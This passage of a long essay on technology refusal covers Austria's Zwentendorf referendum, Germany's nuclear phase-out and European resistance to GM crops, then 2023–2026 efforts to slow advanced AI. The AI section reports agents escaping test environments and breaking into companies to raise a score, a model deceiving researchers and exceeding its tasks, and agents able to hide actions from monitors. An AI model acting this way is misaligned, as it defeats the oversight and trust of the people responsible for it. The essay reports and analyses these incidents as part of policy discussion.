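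The early opponents were mostly conservative nature lovers. In Vorarlberg, in the far west, some 20,000 people demonstrated against a plant that Switzerland wanted to build across the border. Left-wing groups joined the movement in the mid-1970s, and in 1976 a national alliance demanded that Zwentendorf never start. The government mistakenly assumed that people objected because they knew too little, and arranged public debates with experts around the country. Opponents filled the halls, and newspapers reported that ordinary citizens, some of them young women, challenged the scientists.

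The Social Democratic chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, had a majority in parliament and could have started the plant without other parties' votes, but he wanted the conservative People's Party (ÖVP) to share responsibility for it. The ÖVP saw a chance to use the issue in the next election, and in summer 1978 its leader, Josef Taus, broke off talks, saying the safety questions were still open. Kreisky then turned to a referendum, which his own party's youth organisation had proposed, according to the House of Austrian History's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*. Polls predicted a comfortable win for the government.

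On 5 November the opponents won by 29,469 votes, 1,606,308 to 1,576,839 (50.47% to 49.53%), on a turnout of 64.1%. Vorarlberg had only around 300,000 inhabitants, but 84.4% of its voters voted against, and at that ratio 43,000 voters are enough to produce the whole national margin. The campaign against a Swiss power station may therefore have decided the vote on an Austrian one at the other end of the country.

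### Votes against the chancellor

Shortly before the vote, Kreisky hinted that he might resign if he lost. Many Austrians have believed ever since that conservatives who had nothing against nuclear power voted no to get rid of him. Each supporter of the plant who voted no instead of yes changed the margin by two votes, so 14,735 such voters, or fewer than one voter in 200, could have decided the result.

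Bayer puts more weight on conservatives who stayed at home. The ÖVP told its supporters to follow their conscience, so nobody mobilised the many of them who favoured nuclear power, and turnout was low where the party was strong. Pelinka (1983), in *The nuclear power referendum in Austria*, similarly says the campaign indirectly became a contest between government and opposition.

The campaigner Heinz Stockinger disputes this in *„Kreisky-Effekt“ zugunsten des Nein*, an article for PLAGE, an anti-nuclear group in Salzburg. He cites a survey of 1,500 Austrians from summer 1980, in which 52.5% still opposed the plant. Among people who were certain to vote in a new referendum, 51.4% were in favour, but among the 36% who might stay at home, 64% were against. The pollsters said most of these possible abstainers were Social Democrats who didn't want to vote against their party. If they behaved the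 same way in 1978, Kreisky's popularity also kept some opponents of the plant from voting.

This is a good point, but the survey can't show how many conservatives voted against Kreisky two years earlier. The plant would quite likely have opened if the parties had stayed united. It would also have opened without the movement, because the parties did not disagree about nuclear power until the movement made it a public issue. In a vote this close, several things can each have been necessary to the result. The opponents could not have planned on the ÖVP's tactics, but they had built enough support to benefit from them.

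### How a narrow result became permanent

In December 1978 parliament unanimously passed the Atomsperrgesetz, a law that banned building nuclear power stations in Austria or starting existing ones. Few people thought the matter closed, and in 1980 trade unions organised a petition to reverse the ban. The government tried to arrange a second referendum in 1985. The plant's owner argued that the law amounted to expropriation and, according to a court decision published on JUSLINE, demanded about 7.2 billion schillings in compensation (some 524 million euros at the later fixed rate). Bayer reports that public opinion was moving towards starting the plant.

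Then a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986. Müller finds in *Austria*, a chapter on the country's energy policy, that the parties agreed to reject nuclear power only after the accident, and were soon competing over who could best fight reactors in neighbouring countries. The referendum had kept the plant closed for seven and a half years before Chernobyl persuaded almost everyone to reject nuclear power. In 1999 parliament passed the *Bundesverfassungsgesetz für ein atomfreies Österreich*, which gave the ban constitutional rank, so lifting it now takes a two-thirds majority.

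Austria's ban on nuclear power still has broad support. In April 2026 every party in parliament voted to continue the anti-nuclear policy and to oppose small modular reactors, according to 5min.at's *Österreich bekräftigt striktes „Nein“ zur Atomkraft*. Kronen Zeitung's *Hofer fordert Änderung des Atomsperrgesetzes* (2026) reports that on 1 December Norbert Hofer, a politician from the right-wing Freedom Party (FPÖ) who now also speaks for an energy technology company, called for the law to change. The party dismissed this as a private opinion the same day (FPÖ, 2026). Austria's abandonment of nuclear power has lasted, but other countries' refusals look less secure. News.at's *Schweizer Parlament hebt AKW-Neubauverbot auf* (2026) reports that the Swiss parliament voted in June to lift its ban on new nuclear plants, though Swiss voters will make the final decision.

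### Learning that never happened

The Austrian campaigners got what they wanted, but a successful refusal can still leave people worse off. Utilities replaced some of the electricity Zwentendorf would have produced with a coal-fired station at nearby Dürnrohr, and coal smoke kills people even when a station is running normally.

AI Impacts points to a less visible loss, which is that engineers learn less when they build fewer plants. If each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%, opponents who halt construction after the third doubling leave the technology about two and a half times as expensive as it would have been after the seventh. They also prevent small experiments with new designs, including safer ones. People then have new reasons not to build the technology, because it is still expensive and its problems remain unsolved.

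The Austrian debate may contain an example of opposition raising a technology's price, which then becomes a reason to keep opposing it. SPÖ-Parlamentsklub's *SPÖ-Herr* (2026), the Social Democrats' reply to Hofer, says that electricity from small reactors would cost 18 to 50 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 3 to 8 cents for wind and solar power. The party cites this price as a reason to keep the ban. If AI Impacts' argument is right, the price is partly a result of decades of opposition around the world.

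AI Impacts relies on Peter Lang's 2017 estimate that nuclear power might now cost a tenth as much if the early cost trend had continued. The estimate extends a trend from the industry's first years over half a century, and costs rose even in France, which kept building reactors. Manufacturers may also learn more about cutting costs from making millions of solar panels than from building a few reactors at a time. The argument that nuclear power would have become cheaper is convincing, but the tenfold difference is speculation.

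The same process can help a refusal last. Once a technology has fallen behind, fewer investors want it, and the people who refused it are less tempted to adopt it.

### Germany's phase-out

Germany refused nuclear power after decades of using it. The Greens won only 6.7% of the vote in 1998, but the Social Democrats needed them to govern, and in 2000 the coalition agreed with the utilities to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government postponed the closures in 2010 but reversed itself after the Fukushima accident in March 2011, shutting eight of the country's 17 reactors almost at once. The last three closed in April 2023, and Germany has so far not returned to nuclear power, though other countries still use it.

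In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly power plant records and a machine-learning model to estimate which plants would have run between 2011 and 2017 if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. They estimated that the phase-out cost society 3 to 8 billion euros a year, mostly because air pollution from fossil fuels shortened people's lives. Their 2019 working paper had estimated that it caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year.

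Defenders of the phase-out reply that it prevented accidents. Suppose a serious accident would cost 500 billion euros, well above the Japanese government's estimates for Fukushima. The closures would pay for themselves only if the eight reactors together had a 0.6% to 1.6% chance of causing one each year. That is one accident in every 500 to 1,300 years of running a single reactor. The world had seen two accidents on that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 15,000 such years. German reactors would have had to be several times more dangerous than average, which few experts believed.

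A better reply challenges the assumption by Jarvis and his colleagues that Germany would have had just as much wind and solar power with its reactors open. If the promise to close them helped win support for renewable energy, the phase-out deserves some credit for the coal that renewables displaced. This is a good defence of the anti-nuclear movement, which helped to create the German subsidies that made solar panels cheaper worldwide. It is a weaker defence of the 2011 decision, because the main subsidy law dates from 2000 and solar power was already booming when Merkel extended the reactors' lives in 2010.

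Critics can also question the death toll, which depends on models of how small increases in pollution affect health. Europe's cap on carbon emissions complicates estimates of the climate damage, since German utilities that burned more coal had to buy permits that other firms would have used. But the cap doesn't limit soot, and most of the estimated cost comes from local air pollution. Germany has burned much less coal in recent years, so the annual toll is probably lower now. The evidence is fairly strong that the closures did more harm than good in the years studied.

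### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Bayer cites Ulrike Felt's research on how Austrians look back to Zwentendorf when they deal with other new technologies, including genetic modification. In April 1997 more than 1.2 million Austrians, about a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against genetic modification.

Elsewhere in Europe, shoppers were at first less hostile. From 1996 two British supermarket chains, Sainsbury's and Safeway, sold tomato purée made from genetically modified tomatoes. It was clearly labelled as modified, cost less than ordinary purée, and sold well. But Europeans had just learned that beef their governments had called safe could give them a fatal brain disease. American exporters were also mixing modified soybeans with ordinary ones, so customers could not tell which foods contained the modified ones. In 1998 the frozen-food chain Iceland removed modified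 ingredients from its own products, and by the end of 1999 most of its larger British rivals had done the same or promised to.

Most of these customers had not refused genetically modified food outright. In 2004 the economists Charles Noussair, Stéphane Robin and Bernard Ruffieux reported an experiment in which French shoppers bid real money for food. About 35% would not buy a product with modified ingredients at any price, 42% would buy it if it was cheap enough, and 23% didn't mind. A supermarket that dropped the ingredients kept all three groups, much as drinks companies keep all their customers by making every drink kosher. Replacing the little soya in a biscuit was cheap, and shoppers could taste no advantage in the modified version. Modified foods were not labelled in America, so shoppers there could not tell which to avoid and stores faced much less pressure.

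Governments also stopped approving new crops. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block authorisations until the European Union had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The five had 30 of the member states' 87 votes, and 26 were enough to block a decision. The halt lasted until 2004, when the new rules were in force and the European Commission approved a type of sweetcorn.

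The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003 about Europe's halt in approving genetically modified crops and food. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the halt had caused undue delay and that several national bans lacked a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether modified food was safe or whether Europe could require approval in advance. The ruling made little difference on European farms. Since 2015 member states have been able to ban cultivation without claiming a danger to health or the environment, and 17 countries and four regions soon did so. Farmers in the EU grow only one modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

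Europe still imports millions of tonnes of genetically modified soya a year to feed its animals, and replacing that much would be expensive for livestock farmers. Shops don't have to label the meat, milk or eggs, so shoppers can't tell which products come from animals fed on it. Refusal has therefore limited the use of modified crops in Europe without ending it. They are largely absent from fields and supermarket shelves but common in animal feed.

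The refusal also caused losses outside Europe. In 2014 Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies and found that, on average, modified crops had raised yields by 22% and cut pesticide use by 37%, with larger gains in developing countries. Much of the gain came from insect-resistant cotton and maize, so European farmers would probably have gained less. But some African governments avoided the crops partly because they feared losing European customers. In 2002 Zambia turned away American maize during a food shortage, citing health risks and the threat to its exports.

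Newer gene-editing methods have reopened the question, because they let breeders make small changes to a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. In 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that edited plants fall under the same rules as older modified crops. Many scientists found this absurd, because those rules exempt many plants that breeders create by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals, which changes far more genes at random.

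In December 2025 negotiators for the EU's member states and the European Parliament agreed to treat many edited plants almost like conventional ones. Breeders would not need the usual risk assessment for a plant with only a few small changes, and seed bags would carry a label but food would not. The rules would apply two years after they become law, so in 2026 edited plants still need the same approval as other modified crops. Without food labels, shoppers will find edited plants harder to avoid unless they buy organic food, where these plants remain forbidden. The negotiators kept the stricter rules for plants edited to tolerate weedkillers or produce their own insecticide, the two traits that campaigners fought over in the 1990s.

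## Attempts to slow or stop advanced AI

European shoppers could refuse genetically modified food because supermarkets could sell them unmodified food instead. People who fear advanced AI expect it to affect them whether or not they use it, so most have tried to influence the companies that build it and the governments that could restrain those companies. The outcome is still undecided, and the situation changed a good deal in the second half of 2026.

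### The first calls for a slowdown

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) addressed people who feared that someone would build a machine able to destroy humanity. Many of them hoped to build a safe machine first, which could then prevent the dangerous one. Katja Grace, who led AI Impacts, thought they should at least consider trying to stop anyone from building the dangerous machine while nobody knew how dangerous it was. She complained that her colleagues would attempt an enormously hard technical problem but gave up on coordination because it looked hard. Her view soon became more common among AI safety researchers, though the release of ChatGPT three weeks before her essay may have changed more minds than the essay did.

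In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. No leading laboratory announced a pause and no government imposed one. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Few of the signers were training large models, unlike the biologists who signed Berg's letter in 1974, who could stop the experiments themselves.

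Dario Amodei, who was already running Anthropic when the signers asked it and other AI companies to stop, still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that the models of the time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from them about how to make powerful AI safe. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is one half of Collingridge's dilemma. The other half is that a halt would have been easier in 2023, when companies had much less money at stake. Six months might also have been enough to start setting up the inspections that Amodei now wants.

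### Opposition from outside the companies

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost all intellectual work. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The request went further than the one in 2023 because the ban could last indefinitely. No major government has adopted the ban.

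Residents have had more success against individual data centres, the warehouses of computers where companies train and run AI. Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of American projects that local opposition blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large data centre. That autumn Google withdrew a plan for one in Indianapolis, and Microsoft did the same in Caledonia, Wisconsin. Like the opponents of Harvard's balloon flight, these residents had to persuade only the few people who could refuse a site.

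Most opponents objected to a data centre's noise, water use or electricity use, not to advanced AI. Microsoft said it would look for another site in the region, and the Tucson developer pursued its project outside the city. A company can train a model in one place and sell it everywhere, so a local refusal often just moves the work. Enough refusals would make computing power scarcer and more expensive, but there is little sign so far that they have delayed any leading model.

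### Employees ask for a brake

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, some of them anonymous, published an open letter. According to TIME, they wanted AI companies to stop using agreements that kept staff from criticising them over risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously, to support open criticism and not to retaliate. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because these cover illegal activity, and many of their concerns were about legal activity.

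Two years later, many more employees spoke out. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that they wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). The programmer Simon Willison puts the number of signers at 1,324 a few days later.

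The jump from thirteen names to more than a thousand may only resemble one of Kuran's cascades, in which people reveal doubts they had kept to themselves. The two groups asked for different things, and signing was much safer in 2026. Amodei had signed, so his staff had no reason to fear him, and *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes a statement in which OpenAI endorsed the letter. The 2026 signers asked for a way to slow down if necessary, not for a slowdown, and none of them had to stop work.

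Jacob Coxon gave up unvested shares when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone. Alberto's newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* credits his resignation with making safety concerns mainstream. Unlike Joseph Rotblat, who had agreed to hide his reasons when he left Los Alamos, Coxon could publish his. A single resignation explained in public can influence people even if the company fills the job within a month.

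### Amodei's essay and the other companies

*We Must Pace the Frontier* appeared on 12 September, within days of Coxon's resignation. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could outrun people's ability to control the results. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, had attacked other companies' computers in July, and he feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

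Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees to check whether it kept its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei stressed that limiting the pace of progress did not mean halting training.

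The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind soon expressed support. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Their promises were limited. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed to admit evaluators, but xAI's Elon Musk gave only a three-word endorsement. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would protect people from misuse but not from a system that escapes from the laboratory.

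Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had already described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma in July. Each company says it would slow down if the others did, as a player in an assurance game would. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma has reason to say the same thing, because it gains if its rivals believe it and stop. The two can be told apart by what companies do when stopping would hurt them.

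### Why companies paused in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic held back training or a product at least four times in the second half of the year.

| Company and time | What it held back | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to August | Some training of its newest models | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled, with a successor about seven weeks later |
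| Anthropic, November | First stage of training for its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI announced in August that it was slowing its AI training, clearly because of a security incident. During a cybersecurity test, its agents escaped from a closed environment and broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score. Axios reports that Altman said this forced OpenAI to pause training, and Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, also traces the slowdown to the escape. OpenAI disclosed the attack a week before employees published their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", so the letter probably did not start the pause, though it may have made a longer one easier to defend.

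The September pause also followed an incident, in which a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI set teams of agents to look for other ways out of their closed environments and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026), after an 11-day pause (ANI, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). OpenAI says the pause put it at a real disadvantage to competitors, but continuing would have been risky for business too. It has had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them might sue.

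Employees had more influence over GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI stopped the release because its researchers raised concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. But few customers would pay for a model that ignores instructions, so OpenAI might have held it back for commercial reasons alone. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

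On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model from November to January, and said that no particular incident was the reason. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller experiments continued, and Amodei admits they will make up some of the lost time.

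Sceptics suspected a commercial motive for the delay. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, raising a record $81 billion, and its share price rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The rise suggests that a six-week delay did not frighten investors, which makes the delay weaker evidence that the company would accept a serious loss. But one day's rise doesn't show why Amodei delayed the training, or even that the announcement caused the rise.

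Outside campaigners did not directly cause any of the four, but they had kept the idea of a pause in public discussion since 2023, so it was familiar when the companies had a reason to use it. By September, Google, Meta and Anthropic had also disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests, so the main rivals had similar reasons to hold back. AI Impacts notes that opponents of nuclear power and of challenge trials still cite disasters from years or decades ago, but it cannot say how far those events created the opposition and how far they merely serve as good examples. If people keep citing the incidents of 2026 in the same way, the largest effect of those incidents may be on future laws.

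### Pressure to keep going

In February 2026 Anthropic had removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It no longer intended to pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A company that can withdraw such a pledge can also cut a delay short, and Amodei now says that only a law can make sure everyone complies.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a newly trained frontier model help with research on future models, with an exception for safety work, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. He considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

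President Trump has refused to slow down. Alberto quotes his response to the September essay, "whoever wins AI wins". On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. It resembles the first of Amodei's steps, because auditors can find out what a company is doing, but it does not limit how fast the company develops AI.

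The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. The channel could keep an accident from becoming a crisis, and the two governments may learn to trust each other a little more. Neither has agreed to slow its AI development. China's state-run Global Times accused Amodei of trying to shut China out and preserve American dominance.

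### How AI compares with earlier cases

The supply of chips is the feature of advanced AI most like a past success, because it creates a chokepoint much as plutonium and enriched uranium do for nuclear weapons. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and Amodei wants to keep those restrictions, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. But these restrictions are meant to hold back only China. Holding back everyone would require suppliers to give up their best customers, and the chips already in data centres would keep working.

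Few companies can build the most capable models, which makes negotiation easier. Alberto thinks two American firms dominate, and even a generous count of serious rivals would fit around a table, as Berg and his co-signers did. But AI Impacts points out that the danger from most earlier technologies grew with their quantity, so two nuclear power stations are about twice as bad as one. A single AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case restraint as strong as that on nuclear power would not be enough.

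Openly released models, which anyone can download and run, have no counterpart in the earlier cases. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that they were about four months behind the best closed models. If the leading companies stopped for a year and open-model developers kept their pace, open models would catch up after about four months and then pull ahead. Catching up would probably take longer, because some of these developers train new models on the leaders' output. Still, nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. Willison notes that much of the industry, though not Anthropic, signed a letter in favour of open models just before "Pacing the Frontier" came out.

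Some uses of advanced AI have substitutes. Existing models can write software and answer questions, and chemists can use narrower systems that predict protein shapes. Governments could therefore restrict the most general systems without giving up AI altogether. But there is no obvious substitute for a system that could do most scientific research by itself, which the leading companies most want to build and their critics most fear.

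Military value makes refusal harder. Nixon could give up germ weapons because the United States had nuclear ones, and Sweden could give up pursuing nuclear weapons because it expected American protection. The United States and China have nobody to protect them from each other's AI. Smaller countries could rely on an ally, as Sweden did, but most of them are not building frontier models. The founders of Mechanize would say that nobody can forgo a technology like this.

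Detection is in some ways easier than it was for Soviet germ weapons and in other ways harder. A large data centre uses as much electricity as a city and is visible from space. But AI Impacts warns that a data centre training a dangerous model may look like one updating a search engine, so inspectors would have to go inside, and even then they might miss a good deal. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported in October that OpenAI's agents could have used a flaw in the company's internal systems to hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

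In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. It has begun to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a step towards shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Such figures would help companies check that a rival was staying below a limit, but they would also show how close behind the rival was. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, such knowledge can make teams less careful.

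Investment in AI has gone much further than it had in the fields where scientists stopped their work. Berg's group acted two years before Boyer co-founded Genentech. In 2023 AI Impacts put annual funding for AI at around $100 billion, and Anthropic has since raised most of that in a single share sale. OpenAI is seeking investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. AI Impacts doubts that a taboo like the one on geoengineering research could work in a field where so many people have already built careers.

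Chip supply and the small number of leading companies make a slowdown more feasible than talk of a race suggests, if the American and Chinese governments both want one. The other features make lasting abandonment much less likely. They also mean that companies acting alone could gain only a few months before open models and foreign rivals caught up.

### The case against slowing down

A delay would harm many people. Amodei, who supports pacing, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths, far more than critics attribute to the refusal of nuclear power or genetically modified crops.

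Supporters of a slowdown can reply that 6 million is less than a thousandth of the 8 billion people now alive, so a year's delay saves lives on average if it reduces the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,300. Anyone who takes that danger seriously will consider this a low threshold. But the same calculation works for any imaginable catastrophe, so the argument needs some evidence that AI could kill everyone and that a year of extra work would make this less likely. The incidents of 2026 are evidence for the much weaker claim that companies do not fully control their agents. Medical research could also continue with existing models during a slowdown.

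A second objection is that only careful developers would slow down, so a less responsible company or government would build the most powerful systems first. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article that mocks Amodei, points out that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, so a month's delay may now mean about twice as much lost progress.

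How much this matters depends on the length of the delay and the size of the lead. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-week delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead. A year's halt could use up all of it. Grace (2023) instead argues in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* that one side can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of this one may be the AI itself, in which case a country gains nothing by getting there first. As in the assurance game, this argument helps only if both sides believe it. Amodei proposes negotiating while keeping advanced chips from China, which protects the American lead but makes it harder to convince Beijing that the aim is safety.

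The third objection concerns whoever enforces the slowdown. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but says nothing about the officials who could switch it off. He also expects rules that only rich companies can afford to follow, which would protect them from newcomers. Under Amodei's proposal, a regulator could ban the release of a dangerous model. If a government kept such models for its own police and army, it would gain power, and citizens would lose the protection of competition between suppliers.

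Lawmakers could apply the rules only to the few developers who spend the most, make the regulator's powers expire unless renewed, and bind the government's own laboratories too. Binding government laboratories would be the hardest to pass, because armed forces usually get exemptions. Doing nothing could also concentrate power, because a company whose systems improved themselves faster than anyone could follow might gain more power than any regulator. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days gives officials far less control than the global policing that Bostrom described, so the objection is weaker against it than against an indefinite worldwide ban.

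A pause might also be followed by a sudden leap. Suppose that each year the computing power used in the largest training runs normally grows 4.5-fold and better methods make it three times as effective. These figures, which are close to estimates Epoch AI published in 2024, multiply to a 13.5-fold yearly increase in effective computing power. If governments capped training runs for a year while factories kept making chips and researchers kept improving methods, developers could make the whole 13.5-fold jump as soon as the cap ended. After a year without stronger models, people would have to adapt to a year's progress at once.

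The jump that would follow a pause is a good argument against capping training alone. If governments also stopped the stock of chips from growing, the jump would be only threefold, and AI would be permanently about seven months behind its original schedule. Researchers would probably find fewer improvements, since they test many of their ideas in large training runs. Governments could avoid much of the remaining jump by raising the cap in steps, but they would have to keep enforcing the cap long after the pause ended.
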